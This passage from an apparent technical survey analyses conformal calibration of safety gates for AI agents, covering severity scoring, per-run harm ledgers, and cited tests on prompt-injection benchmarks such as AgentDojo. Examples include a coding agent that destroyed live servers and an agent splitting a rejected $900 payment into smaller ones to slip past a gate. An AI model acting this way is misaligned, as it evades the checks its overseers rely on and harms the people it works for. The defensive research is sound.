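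Using the product as the severity score also counts frequency twice, because the calibration set already records how often the agent proposes each kind of harmful action. The score should still include the probability that an executed action does damage.

### Harm that occurred and harm that could have occurred

An operator can score the harm an action caused or the harm it could credibly have caused. Actual harm can be read from records, but it exists only for actions that the system executed, and it depends on luck. A near-miss, such as a deletion that a colleague happens to notice and undo, scores almost zero. Scoring potential harm gives near-misses informative scores and also provides the severities that the calibration rule requires for deferred actions. This method requires a model of consequences, and the scores can be no better than that model.

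An incident from 2026 shows how scoring severity by what occurred differs from scoring it by what could have occurred. *Tools Give Models Hands*, by petermccannstrain, retells a man's first-person account of using a coding agent to tidy up the cloud servers behind an online community. The tool that manages such servers keeps a file linking their written description to the machines that exist. The file was missing, so the tool had no record of the live servers, and one instruction then destroyed them. A score based on what occurred would count the length of the outage, the cost of rebuilding and any data the owner lost for good. A score based on what could have occurred would depend on how recent the backups were and how likely they were to fail. The same instruction run on a practice copy would have done no harm, so a score that ignored the command's target would be wrong in one case or the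 other.

Suppose that wiping a database has a severity of 10 if the backup works and 1,000 if it fails, and that one backup in ten fails. The expected severity is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 109. If the calibration set contains 20 such actions and the operator records what occurred, there is a 12% chance that no backup failed. The 20 cases then add 200 to the total instead of the expected 2,180, and the threshold comes out too high. Giving each case its expected severity of 109 removes this source of luck. Limiting the average of these scores still limits the harm that occurs, provided that the 10% is right and that the gate's danger score uses no information about the backups that the 10% estimate doesn't account for. If the true failure rate is 10% and the operator assumes 1%, each case scores 19.9 instead of 109.

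A more cautious operator might score the worst credible outcome, 1,000, in all 20 cases. Scores that are too high never break the limit, but these are about nine times too high, so the gate would defer many actions it could have executed within the budget. Someone also has to decide how unlikely an outcome must be before it no longer counts as credible.

Every action in the calibration set has to be scored with the same measure of harm. This is easy to get wrong with logs from a system that already has a gate. If executed actions are scored by recorded harm and deferred ones by worst credible harm, the average mixes two different quantities, and the old gate's decisions determine the mixture.

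### Features that set the score

An operator can mostly judge an action's severity from five features: whether anyone can reverse it, how much money it moves, how many people it affects, what data it exposes, and what permissions the agent holds. The operator can express each feature as a quantity that can be summed.

| Feature | Quantity that adds up | What a simple rank conceals |
|---|---|---|
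| Reversibility | Cost of restoring the earlier state, plus the expected permanent loss | A sent email and an erased archive are both irreversible |
| Money | Amount lost after refunds and recoveries | A wrong payment may come back the next day |
| People affected | Number of people times the harm to each | A thousand small delays and one serious injury |
| Data exposed | Number of records times a cost per record | A mailing list and a set of medical files |
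| Permissions | The most damage that the agent's access allows | Wide access that the action did not use |

Unlike the other four, permissions limit what could happen but don't measure what is likely to happen. They are therefore more useful for setting the largest possible score, which the section on the severity cap covers, than for scoring a particular action.

Harms measured in the same unit can be added. If an agent sends a spreadsheet of 400 customer records to the wrong address, and the operator puts the harm at $2 a record plus three hours of staff time at $50 an hour, the severity is 950. The $2 is debatable, but because it is stated, a reviewer who thinks $20 is right can see that the score would be 8,150.

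Existing severity scales tend not to measure harm in a common unit that can be added up. The five levels that Vatanpour and colleagues adapted from Britain's National Health Service run from minimal injury to death. The middle levels are defined by extra days in hospital (1 to 3, 4 to 15, more than 15), which can be added, but death is not assigned a number of days. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10, calculates its scores with a formula that compresses differences between the most severe impacts. In version 3.1, a complete loss of confidentiality has an impact value of 0.56, while a complete loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability has a value of 1 − (1 − 0.56)³, or about 0.91, which is only 1.6 times as much. A flaw that scores 9 is more severe than one that scores 3, but not three times as severe in any unit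 of damage.

The largest set of ratings for agent actions comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), in which the company's own model, Claude, rated the risk of 998,481 tool calls from 1 to 10. The calls were drawn at random from the traffic of outside customers. A score of 1 means that nothing would follow if the action went wrong, and 10 means that it could cause substantial harm, so the scores measure potential harm. The researchers grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. The average was 6.0 for calls that hid code for stealing access keys, 4.4 for retrieving patients' medical records, 3.6 for installing fixes on live web applications, 2.2 for automatic cryptocurrency trading, and 1.1 for routine system-health checks. Many of the riskiest calls were probably tests. Only 0.8% of calls appeared to be irreversible, and the example given, an email to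 a customer, would usually do little harm.

These ratings are good for finding the risky parts of a large body of traffic, but an operator could not use them directly as severities. The scale starts at 1, so a gate that executed only harmless calls would record an average loss of 1. Subtracting 1 from every score fixes this but changes the ratios between scores, so that the key-stealing calls look 50 times as risky as the health checks instead of 5.5 times. The definition of the scale does not determine which ratio is right.

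Outsiders cannot easily establish how accurate the ratings are. Anthropic checked them against internal data where it could, but privacy rules prevented its staff from reading the underlying calls. Claude also judged each call in isolation, so a harmless step that prepared for a damaging one could get a low score. The next section covers whether to score steps or whole runs.

### How much the choice of weights matters

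If nobody knows the exact exchange rate between levels of harm, an operator can try several and see whether the decisions change. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, did this for a system that answers questions about medical images and skips human review when its confidence is high enough. They used five general-purpose models that read both images and text, and three public question sets: SLAKE (X-rays and other scans), PATH-VQA (pathology slides) and GMAI-MMBench (images from many specialities). A language model drafted the classification of the 41 question types into low, moderate and high harm, and the researchers reviewed it, but no clinician did.

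They then compared three sets of weights for the tiers: (1, 1, 1), (1, 2, 4) and (1, 3, 9). An error on a high-harm question counts as much as four errors on low-harm questions under the second set, and nine under the third. For each set, they found the largest share of the weighted workload that the system could accept while errors made up at most 20% of the accepted answers' weight. They chose the threshold using the correct answers, so the figures are the best that any threshold could achieve and carry no guarantee.

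| Questions and confidence score | Weights (1, 1, 1) | Weights (1, 2, 4) | Weights (1, 3, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE, probe trained with real and blank images | 34.6% | 24.6% | 19.9% |
| SLAKE, model's own estimate that it is right | 29.5% | 20.9% | 16.3% |
| GMAI-MMBench, probe trained with real and blank images | 4.5% | 6.9% | 7.7% |
| GMAI-MMBench, average token log-likelihood | 10.9% | 12.0% | 12.4% |
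| PATH-VQA, average token log-likelihood | 1.9% | 1.5% | 1.3% |

The choice of weights hardly affected which confidence score worked best, but it had a large effect on how much work the system could take over. On SLAKE, the steep weights cut the accepted share roughly in half for every confidence score, but on GMAI-MMBench they raised it slightly.

The models' accuracy explains this. On SLAKE, they answered 79% of low-harm questions correctly, 59% of moderate ones and 43% of high-harm ones, so few of their confident answers were to high-harm questions. These questions made up 14.9% of the set but only 5.3% of the answers that the trained probe accepted under equal weights. On GMAI-MMBench, accuracy rose with harm, from 38% to 50%, because the models were better at diagnosing disease than at judging image quality. Giving high-harm questions more weight there therefore favored questions that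 the models answered comparatively well.

Part of the fall on SLAKE comes from the change in weights alone. Under the weights (1, 3, 9), high-harm questions make up 15% of the questions but about 38% of the weighted workload. If the trained probe had kept its equal-weights threshold, the same accepted answers would have made up about 27.5% of the weighted workload instead of 34.6%. The rest of the fall, to 19.9%, came from the stricter threshold required when errors were weighted more heavily.

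Changing the severity weights from (1, 2, 4) to (1, 3, 9) has a stronger effect in conformal risk control than in the method of Khanmohammadi and colleagues, unless the operator also changes the harm budget. Their method divides weighted errors by the weight of the accepted answers, so doubling every weight makes no difference. In conformal risk control, the budget is a fixed amount of severity per case. Steeper weights raise the total that the rule compares with this budget. They also raise the cap B from 4 to 9, which more than doubles the amount added for the unseen case.

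### What wrong scores do to the limit

The guarantee covers the scores that went into the calibration, and true harm can be larger. Let W now be the true severity of the next action and R the severity that the scoring process would record for it. Let X be 1 if the gate executes the action and 0 if it defers. If the process scores the next case in the same way as the calibration cases, the rule ensures that E[XR] ≤ α. The true expected harm is E[XW], and since W = R + (W − R),

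E[XW] = E[XR] + E[X(W − R)] ≤ α + E[X · max(W − R, 0)].

True expected harm is at most the budget plus the expected under-scoring on executed actions. Under-scoring on deferred actions doesn't count, because those actions do no harm. Over-scoring would reduce the total, but the inequality omits it because an operator seldom knows how much there is.

If true severity is never more than c times the recorded score, the bound simplifies to E[XW] ≤ c·E[XR] ≤ cα. In the database example, the operator who assumed too low a failure rate recorded 19.9 when the true severity was 109, so c is about 5.5. If no other score understates severity by a larger factor, a budget of 0.11 limits true expected harm to about 0.60. An operator who trusts c can calibrate with α/c instead, which limits true expected harm to α. This takes more calibration data, because the smaller budget still has to cover the term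 for the unseen case.

No value of c covers a severe harm with a recorded score of zero, because c times zero is zero. Suppose one proposed action in 1,000 has a true severity of 100 and a recorded severity of 0. If the gate executes all of these actions, they add 0.1 to expected harm, nearly as much as the whole budget of α = 0.11, and the increase does not appear in the calibration data. A mixed bound covers both kinds of error. If true severity is at most c times the recorded score in all but a share δ of cases, and never exceeds M, then true expected harm is at most cα + δM. With c = 3, δ = 0.001 and M = 100, the bound is 0.33 + 0.1 = 0.43. The second term needs a finite M, and a later section deals with harm that has no upper limit.

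The gate is likely to execute actions whose severity was scored too low. If the same language model, or two models with similar training, supplies both the danger score and the severity score, both scores will miss the same harms. A harmful action that is missed this way gets a low danger score, so the gate executes it, and a severity of zero, so it adds nothing to the calibration loss. If 1% of all severity scores are too low, the share among executed actions may therefore be higher. Using people, or a quite different method, to score severity makes it less likely that the two errors coincide.

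The direction of a rater's mistakes matters as much as their number. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used language models to mark answers right or wrong, which is easier than grading harm, and compared three of them with a human annotator on 200 free-text answers. GPT-5-mini agreed with the annotator on 96.5% and Claude Sonnet 5 on 97.0%. But in six of its seven errors GPT-5-mini rejected an answer that the annotator accepted, while in five of its six errors Claude Sonnet 5 accepted an answer that the annotator rejected. Gemini 3 Flash agreed on 92.0%, and 15 of its 16 errors were acceptances. A wrong answer marked as right gets a severity of zero, so the strict rater's mistakes mostly make the limit conservative, while the lenient raters' mistakes mostly undermine it. Running GPT-5-mini again with the same instructions changed 5.5% of its labels.

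An operator can estimate under-scoring by having experts rescore a random sample of cases. This audit will show whether typical scores are off by a factor of two or five, but it is much less informative about rare severe harms scored zero. If an audit of m cases finds none, the 95% upper confidence bound on their share is still about 3/m. For 300 cases that bound is 1%, so harms of severity 100 could add 1 to expected harm, about nine times the budget of 0.11. To show that such harms add no more than 0.01, the experts would have to check about 30,000 cases and find none.

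### Police and medical ratings of crash injuries

Road-safety records offer an unusually large test of severity scores, because hospitals later examine some of the people whose injuries police have already rated. *CHOIR* (Rafe and Das, 2026) uses US police's five-level KABCO scale: no injury (O), possible injury (C), minor injury (B), serious injury (A) and death (K). Its method turns a model's prediction of the level a police report will record into a range of neighbouring levels. Rafe and Das applied it to one driver from each of 4.04 million Texas crashes from 2017 to 2023, keeping 810,082 drivers for testing.

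To limit severity-weighted error, each lettered severity level is assigned a cost from the US government's scale of crash costs, so that the levels can be averaged. If the predicted range leaves out a record's actual level, the loss is that level's cost divided by the cost of a death. Otherwise, the loss is zero. Conformal risk control then limits the average loss. In 100 repeated splits of the data, with a loss that counted only deaths, the mean loss never exceeded its limit by more than 0.5% of that limit at any budget, which is within sampling error.

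A limit on expected harm can hold even when it protects nobody. Most drivers in the records were unhurt, so the average scaled cost of all injuries was only about 0.005. Any budget above that is met even if the ranges miss every injury, and the budgets that Rafe and Das had first planned, 0.01 to 0.10, were all above it. Only 0.31% of test records were fatal, so with the loss that counted only deaths, the rule chose the narrowest ranges it could at those budgets. These ranges left out 62.4% of the deaths, but the limit still held because the missed deaths were only 0.19% of all records. With a budget of 0.0005, the ranges left out 16.2% of the deaths. An operator choosing a harm budget for an agent can make the same check by calculating the expected harm without a gate. If the budget is higher than that, the limit would hold even if the gate blocked nothing.

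These severity levels are the ones the police recorded. To assess the accuracy of such records, Rafe and Das cite a study from another state, which linked Wisconsin crash reports from 2008 to 2012 to medical records. Among 120,534 linked victims, the police level agreed with the level derived from the medical assessment in 51% of cases. In 2.9% of all cases, the police recorded a minor injury, a possible injury or none, but the medical assessment found a serious one. The police also overestimated severity. Of the people they rated seriously injured, 38.2% had the mildest grade of injury on the medical scale. Linked records over-represent people who received medical care, so the agreement rate among all crash victims could be different.

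Rafe and Das then derive what the limit implies for the true injury. They assume the true level is at most one step above or below the recorded one, except in a share δ of cases. They assign each record the cost of the next level up, widen every range by one step in each direction, and prove that the average scaled cost of missed true injuries is at most the budget plus δ. This has the same form as the mixed bound above, with the step up in level in place of the factor c.

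The extra term is too large for the bound to be useful. Rafe and Das set δ at 0.02, which is four times the average scaled cost of every injury in the data. Predicting "no injury" for every driver would satisfy the resulting bound, so it is uninformative at any budget. A smaller δ would not fix this. Combining the Wisconsin error rates with the mix of injuries in Texas, they estimate that the police under-rate an injury by two or more steps in about 0.6% of cases, and 0.006 is still more than the average cost of 0.005. Most of those errors are not missed deaths, but the proof has to assign each of them the cost of a death, because the assumption doesn't limit how far beyond one step they go.

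Rafe and Das get a usable result for deaths by assuming that every true death appears in the records as a death. The limit for recorded deaths then applies to true deaths with nothing added. The assumption can fail if a victim dies after the officer files the report. That record scores zero in the loss that counts only deaths, and no factor c can correct it. Rafe and Das therefore restrict the result to complete records. They note that the Wisconsin data cannot confirm the assumption, because those data show that recorded deaths were real but not whether every death was recorded.

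Their records also contain a version of the shared blind spot. The officer who rates the injury also notes whether the driver wore a seat belt, and the model uses that entry to predict the rating. An officer's habits can therefore affect both the prediction and the label used to check it, so the two will agree with each other more often than either agrees with the hospital's assessment.

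## Counting harm per step, per executed action or per run

Once every harmful action has a severity, the operator still has to choose what to average over. An expected harm of 0.1 can mean 0.1 per proposed action, per executed action or per run, where a run is everything an agent does on one task.

Suppose an agent makes 20 proposals in each of 100 runs. The gate executes 400 of the 2,000 proposals and defers the rest. Twenty of the executed actions do harm, each in a different run and with a severity of 10.

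| Average over | Share with harm | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 proposed actions | 1% | 0.1 |
| 400 executed actions | 5% | 0.5 |
| 100 runs | 20% | 2 |

If all 20 harms fell in a single run, the share of runs with harm would drop to 1%, but the average severity per run would still be 2.

### Per proposed action

Feng and colleagues average over proposals, because the n in their calibration rule includes the actions that the gate defers. They write that with α = 0.01, on average "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful". The guarantee is weaker than that. It limits the probability that a proposal is both harmful and executed, so for executed actions

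P(harmful, given executed) = P(harmful and executed) / P(executed) ≤ α / P(executed).

If harmful executions are limited to 1% of proposals and the gate executes 20% of proposals, up to 5% of the executed actions may be harmful. If it executes 90%, up to 1.1% may be. Likewise, a severity budget of 0.11 per proposal allows 0.55 per executed action when the gate executes 20% of proposals. Treating the per-proposal bound as a bound per executed action is therefore least accurate for the strictest gates.

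The gap is small in the paper's tests because the gate executes most actions. On 1,075 held-out actions with a 5% budget, the gate executed about 967, of which 26 were harmful. That is 2.4% of the proposals and 2.7% of the executed actions.

The main test uses Phone-Harm, a benchmark that Feng and colleagues built from 150 harmful and 150 harmless phone tasks. In a third of the harmful tasks the user asks for something harmful, in another third on-screen text tries to redirect the agent, and in the rest the agent makes a mistake on an innocent request. Each step has a yes/no harm label that depends only on the user's goal, the current screen and the proposed action. On the harmful tasks the system executed 79.8% of steps, and 4.37% of all steps were both harmful and executed. The paper reports a harm rate of 5.34% among executed steps, but by its definitions the rate should be 4.37 / 0.798,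 or 5.48%. For two of the unguarded models and a rule-based gate, the reported rate among executed steps is lower than the rate among all steps, which is impossible under those definitions. Feng and colleagues may have averaged some figures over tasks instead of steps.

A rate per proposal also falls when the agent does more harmless work. When Feng and colleagues added the 150 harmless tasks and weighted the two halves equally, their rate fell from 4.37% to 2.19%, although the system had handled the harmful tasks exactly as before. An agent that splits its work into more, smaller steps lowers the rate in the same way.

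A limit on the rate among executed actions would avoid this, but that rate is not monotone. If a gate executes ten actions, one of them harmful, and a stricter threshold defers five of the harmless ones, the rate doubles from 10% to 20%. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the calibration rule to losses like this. The adapted rule starts at the most cautious setting, moves towards more permissive ones, and stops before the first setting that fails. The paper tests it on a language model's medical answers, split into separate claims, where the loss is the share of kept claims that are false. Over 25 random splits, the average loss stayed at or below every target, and the rule kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives. However, the paper's theorem requires a loss that changes smoothly with the threshold, and a gate's loss jumps whenever an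 action crosses the threshold.

The loss also has to count every route to execution. Feng and colleagues use a second model for rejected actions. In a separate test of that model, at the same threshold and on a held-out set of the same size, harmful executions were 5.67% of proposals, above the 5% budget. The system executed about 36 more actions than in the earlier test, and the number of harmful executions rose by about 35. The paper does not explain the difference, but the likely cause is that the second model released some actions that the gate had stopped. The calibration covers only the actions that pass the threshold.

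### From steps to runs

A low failure rate per step can still mean frequent harm per run. If each of K steps fails with probability at most α, the probability that at least one fails can be as high as Kα (Li, 2026, *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*). With 20 steps and a limit of 1% on each, up to 20% of runs may contain a failure, or up to about 18% if the steps fail independently.

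The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, gives each step a limit of α/K. It works however the failures depend on each other, but the per-step limit becomes very strict in long runs. A limit of 5% on a 50-step run leaves 0.1% per step. With a yes/no loss, the calibration rule then needs at least 999 past actions before it can permit any execution, and with exactly 999 it allows no harmful executions among them.

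The correction is also stricter than necessary when failures tend to occur together. Li tested a two-stage system that classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack, using six language models and two datasets. The target was for both stages' answer sets to contain the right label in 90% of cases, and on average they did so in 92.7%. Checking joint failures directly gave a limit 13.7% tighter than adding up the two stages' limits when the sample was large enough, but a looser one when it was small.

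Expected severity is simpler, because averages add up whether or not harms occur together. If the average proposal has an expected harm of at most 0.11 and the average run contains 20 proposals, the expected harm per run is at most 2.2. An operator can also limit expected harm per run directly by treating each run as a single calibration case.

### A ledger for the whole run

*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) calibrates on whole runs, partly because some harms arise from several actions together. In its example, an agent reads a private certificate, copies a field into a note, and later emails the note to someone outside the organization. Each step can look harmless when judged on its own.

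Their gate scores each proposed action before the agent executes it. When a score first exceeds τ, the gate stops the run and hands control to a person or an isolated test environment. A ledger records the harm from the actions executed up to that point, and its final value is the run's loss. The calibration rule is the usual one with B = 1, except that n counts runs.

Per-run calibration requires only the runs to be exchangeable, so the steps within a run may depend on each other in any way. This removes one of the main difficulties with per-step calibration, but it also shrinks the sample. In the made-up example above, 2,000 proposals become 100 cases, so with a yes/no loss no budget below 1/101, about 1%, can pass.

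The guarantee holds only if the ledger never falls as the run grows. Raising τ can only lengthen the executed part of a run, so the loss then never falls as τ rises, which is the monotonicity the proof needs. Subtracting repaired harms would break this, as in the earlier example of the deleted file, so Yu and colleagues keep counting a harm even after the agent undoes it. Each proposal's danger score must also be the same at every threshold, or a looser gate might stop earlier than a stricter one.

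They also prove that dividing harm by the number of steps can hide it. Suppose half of all runs end in a leak at step 100 and the rest are harmless. The harm rate per step is then only 1% in the runs that leak and 0.5% averaged over all runs.

Yu and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out ordinary user tasks while the text its tools return may contain planted instructions to do something else. For each of two 14-billion-parameter language models, they recorded 984 runs without a gate and split them at random 200 times into 492 for calibration and 492 for testing. The ledger covered leaks of private data, payments, irreversible actions, messages to other people and security events. They compared their method with a rule calibrated on a per-step rate, which is 1 divided by the number of executed steps if harm occurred and 0 otherwise.

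| Model | Budget | Per-step rate | Runs with harm | Runs with harm, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 5% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 10% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3 | 5% | 3.4% | 15.4% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3 | 10% | 4.4% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

The per-step rate was within the budget every time, but in three of the four settings the gate did no better than no gate. Yu and colleagues wrote the per-step rule themselves, so this is not a test of the system that Feng and colleagues built. The rule's scorer used only the current proposal, while the scorers in Yu and colleagues' own method also used earlier steps, which may explain some of the difference.

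Calibrating on the ledger kept the average share of harmful runs below the 5% budget, at 3.5% for Qwen2.5 and 4.1% for Qwen3. But at that budget the gate also prevented a lot of useful work, stopping about half of Qwen2.5's runs and 99% of Qwen3's.

What the scorer sees affects how many harmless actions the gate stops. Suppose 20% of the emails an agent proposes are leaks, and the scorer can't tell leaks from harmless emails. By a second result in the paper, a budget of 5% then forces the gate to stop at least 1 − 0.05/0.20 = 75% of the harmless emails. Yu and colleagues give the scorer only the earlier records linked to the proposal by shared data or identifiers. On 80 constructed leaks and 240 similar but harmless runs, every gate stopped all the leaks. The gate that scored the current proposal alone also stopped two thirds of the harmless runs, while the one that scored the full history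 stopped one third and the one that scored the linked records stopped none.

The advantage was less clear on AgentDojo. Scoring linked records instead of the full history raised the share of tasks that Qwen2.5 completed without a handover by about ten percentage points at a 5% budget, but scoring the same number of randomly selected records did about as well. The scorer adds a fixed penalty for each kind of suspicious record in the history, related or not, so a shorter history lowers the scores and causes fewer stops.

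The guarantee also depends on the ledger being accurate. Yu and colleagues detect leaks by looking for exact copies of planted marker strings, so they could miss a paraphrased leak. They have not checked the ledger against human judgments.

### Adding up graded severities

The ledger in these tests records only whether harm has occurred, so a run with one leak has the same loss as a run with a leak and a payment to a fraudster. The loss therefore understates the harm in the recorded runs. There were 169 harmful events in 130 of Qwen2.5's runs and 257 in 221 of Qwen3's.

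The paper's definition allows a ledger with values between 0 and 1, built from yes/no categories. An operator could give a payment a weight of 0.4, a leak 0.3, an irreversible deletion 0.2, and the other two categories 0.05 each, and add each weight the first time its category occurs. This separates mild runs from severe ones, but a second payment adds nothing to the total.

A running total of severities would count the second payment. Let Wⱼ be the severity of the j-th executed action and let B be the largest loss a whole run can have. After t actions the ledger is

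min(B, W₁ + … + Wₜ).

Because no severity is negative, the running total never falls, even with the cap. Suppose a run has six actions with severities 0, 5, 0, 30, 0 and 100, and B is 100. The running total is then 0, 5, 5, 35, 35 and 100. A gate that stops before the fourth action gives the run a loss of 5, and a gate that stops before the sixth gives it 35. The calibration rule sums these losses over runs and adds B for the unseen run.

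When several actions together cause one harm, the operator has to count it only once. In the certificate example, the operator assigns the leak's severity to the email, because nothing has left the organization before the email is sent. A similar rule covers other combinations. After each action, the operator counts the increase in the run's total harm, or zero if the total has fallen.

The cap B is harder to choose for a run than for a single action. In the six-action example the true total is 135, so the cap leaves out 35 units of harm. A higher cap would include them but would also increase the amount added for the unseen run. The next section discusses this trade-off.

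Neither Yu and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues add up graded severities in their tests. Feng and colleagues had some of the information needed to do so, since their 150 harmful tasks comprise 50 each of critical, high and medium risk, but their loss weights all three equally.

### When logged runs can replace live ones

Calibrating on runs takes a shortcut. Instead of running the agent again at every candidate threshold, Yu and colleagues record each run once without a gate and work out where each threshold would have stopped it. The result matches what a live gate would have done if four conditions hold:

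- The gate does nothing that the agent could notice until it stops the run.
- The gate has no side effects on the apps or files before it stops the run.
- The scorer sees the same information live as it does in the log.
- The agent and its environment behave as they did in the recorded run, including any random choices.

Under these conditions, the live run and the recorded one are identical up to the first rejected proposal, so their ledgers are identical too. In practice, new runs only need to come from the same source as the recorded ones, and the random choices need not repeat.

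A gate that gives feedback breaks the first condition. The second model in the system of Feng and colleagues can tell the agent to reconsider, after which the run continues. If the gate rejects a $900 payment, the agent might then propose three payments of $300. A log recorded without the gate contains only the $900 payment, so it can't show whether the gate would catch the smaller ones. To calibrate such a gate, an operator needs runs recorded with the feedback switched on. A gate that asks a person to approve an action and then lets the agent continue has the same problem, because the agent's next proposal depends on the person's answer.

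Yu and colleagues also tested their gate live, on 48 runs with planted instructions and 16 without. The scores matched a recomputation on all 135 proposals, so the software behaved live as it did in replay. The gate stopped 22 of the 48 attacked runs and 7 of the 16 others, and one attacked run still ended with harm in the ledger. They chose these runs to check the software, so the counts don't measure risk in real use. The ledger ends at the handover, so it omits any harm that a person then causes or fails to prevent.

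Even a silent gate depends on new runs resembling the ones used to calibrate it. When Li calibrated a traffic classifier on one dataset and used it on another, its sets of candidate labels never included the right label in any of the 12 tests, although the classifier's first choice was still right in up to 78% of cases. The sets were nearly always empty, which an operator could notice without knowing the right labels.

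### Calibrating on a safe policy

If a change to the agent makes old logs unrepresentative, an operator can sometimes correct for the change. Prinster and colleagues do this with two policies, which are rules that give the probability of each possible action in each situation. They assume that a safe policy already has an expected loss of at most α and that a newer policy performs better but is untested. Their method mixes the two, using as much of the new policy as the safe policy's data can justify.

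In each situation, the mixture caps the new policy's probability for each action at β times the safe policy's, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With β near zero, the mixture is the safe policy, and with a very large β, it is the new one. Suppose the safe policy deletes a file in 1% of cases, the new policy does so in 5%, and β is 2. The mixture then caps the probability of deletion at 2% before rescaling.

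To estimate the harm at a given β, the method multiplies each recorded loss by an importance weight, the action's probability under the mixture divided by its probability under the safe policy. In the example, a recorded deletion with severity 10 counts as about 20. The method raises β in steps, recomputing the weighted average with the usual allowance for the unseen case, and stops before the first value at which that average exceeds α.

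The guarantee is that the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where ε measures how much the chosen β changes, as a proportion, when one case in the data is replaced by another. The extra term grows with the severity cap. With B = 100 and α = 0.11, an ε of 0.001 adds 0.1 to the limit and almost doubles it.

The method requires the probability of every recorded action under each policy, which an operator may not have for a model that another company runs. The exact weights also take too much computation when the data come from a series of policies, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them and estimate the largest weight from a sample. The mix of tasks must stay the same too, because the weights correct only for changes in the agent's own choices. For whole runs, the probability ratios multiply across steps. If each of 20 actions is 1.2 times as likely under the new policy,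 the whole run is about 38 times as likely, and its recorded loss is weighted by that factor.

The experiments did not involve agents that use software tools. In one, a small language model proposed sequences of tokens in an artificial task modelled on designing biological molecules, and the loss was 1 if the sequence was infeasible. Without control, more than 80% of the sequences became infeasible. The method kept the rate near the chosen limit, and limits above 60% also improved the best designs because the model wasted fewer attempts. Such a high limit is reasonable when the harm is a failed experiment, but not when it is destroyed data.

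### Adjusting the threshold after each loss

Conformal decision theory, which Lekeufack and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no calibration set and makes no assumption about the data. It adjusts the system's caution while the system is in use. For a gate, the rule after each action is

τₜ₊₁ = τₜ − η(ℓₜ − α),

where ℓₜ is the latest loss, between 0 and 1, and η is a step size. A loss above α lowers τ and makes the gate stricter, and a loss below α raises it a little. The method requires that enough caution, kept up for long enough, brings the average loss down to a safe level. A gate meets this condition if deferral is harmless, because a very low τ defers everything. The long-run average loss is then at most α, even if an adversary picks the actions.

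Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use this rule to supervise a strong agent with weaker models. Each of these overseers scores the agent's candidate actions and a safe default, such as doing nothing. The system subtracts a penalty from each action's value in proportion to how far its scores differ from the default's, and the rule sets the size of the penalty. In tests on software repairs with a deliberately misaligned agent, and on text games that count ethical violations, the violation rates were close to the targets. But the method cannot penalize an action that every overseer scores the same as the default, however cautious the setting.

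The guarantee is long-run, and early losses can be large. Suppose danger scores lie between 0 and 1, so the gate defers every action when τ is below 0. The gate starts at τ = 1 with α = 0.01 and η = 0.05, and each harmful action has a loss of 1. Each harm lowers τ by about 0.05, so if the agent proposes only harmful actions with a score of 0, the gate executes 21 of them before it begins to defer. More generally, the total loss after T actions is at most αT + τ₁/η + 1, where τ₁ is the starting threshold. This bound allows an average loss of 0.22 after 100 actions and 0.0121 after 10,000, which is close to the target of 0.01.

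A larger η shortens this early period but makes the gate swing more sharply after every loss. Starting with τ just below 0 removes most of the early allowance, because the gate defers everything at first. But every action without a loss raises τ until a harmful action gets through, since only a loss can make the gate stricter.

The rule therefore can't prevent a first irreversible harm. Dividing severities by a cap of 100 turns a harm budget of 0.11 into α = 0.0011. If the agent then wipes a database that has no backup, a harm of severity 100, the rule lowers τ by almost the full step η, but only after the data are gone. About 900 harmless actions later, τ is back where it was and the gate would execute the same command again, since the budget allows one such loss about every 900 actions.

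## The severity cap and the data it demands

The severity cap B also determines how much data an operator needs before a calibrated gate can execute anything. The rule adds B to the observed harm to cover the unseen case, so a calibration set with no harm in it still has a total of B. A threshold can then pass only if

B / (n + 1) ≤ α, or equivalently n ≥ B/α − 1.

With fewer cases, every threshold fails and the system defers everything, however safe the agent is. For a yes/no loss, B is 1, so the smallest possible limit is 1/(n + 1). *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) gives this minimum for robots that decline to carry out risky movements.

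### A payments agent

An agent that pays invoices might have a harm budget of $0.50 per proposed payment. If no payment can lose more than $500, the operator needs at least 500/0.50 − 1 = 999 calibration cases. Raising that cap to $50,000 raises the minimum to 99,999.

| Most a payment can lose | Fewest cases for a $0.50 budget | Days to collect them at 200 a day | Smallest budget with 999 cases |
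|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 99 | under 1 | $0.05 |
| $500 | 999 | 5 | $0.50 |
| $5,000 | 9,999 | 50 | $5 |
| $50,000 | 99,999 | 500 | $50 |

Somebody has to check each of these payments, including the harmless ones. Over 500 days the agent, its suppliers and fraudsters' methods would all change, so the early cases might no longer be exchangeable with new ones.

The minimum number of cases also leaves no budget for observed harm. With 999 cases and a budget of $0.50 per case, the allowed total is $500, and the unseen case uses all of it, so a single duplicate payment of $5 rules out every threshold that would have executed it. With 1,999 cases the allowed total is $1,000, which leaves $500 for observed harm. In general, the unseen case uses a share B/(α(n + 1)) of the budget, so leaving 90% for observed harm takes about ten times the minimum number of cases.

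Published tests with yes/no or fractional losses rarely come near this floor. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated an image labeller on 4,000 photographs to miss at most 10% of the objects in each on average. The unseen case took up 1 unit of an allowed total loss of 400, and the average loss was 9.96%. Feng and colleagues tested a phone agent with 1,075 cases and a 5% limit, so the unseen case took up 1 unit of about 54. If they had scored harms from 1 to 100 and kept the limit at 0.05, the unseen case would have needed 100 units, more than the total allowed, and the gate would have deferred every action.

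### What the budget implies for large harms

A limit on average harm also limits how often large harms occur. If a share p of cases each do harm of at least c, those cases alone add at least p × c to the average. The average is at most α, so

P(harm ≥ c) ≤ α/c.

This is Markov's inequality, which requires only that no harm is negative. With a budget of $0.50, the probability that a proposed payment goes through and loses $50 or more is at most 1%, and the probability that it loses $500 is at most 0.1%. Like the limit on expected harm, these probabilities are averages over calibration sets. They cannot both reach their maximum, because a 0.1% chance of losing $500 already uses the whole budget.

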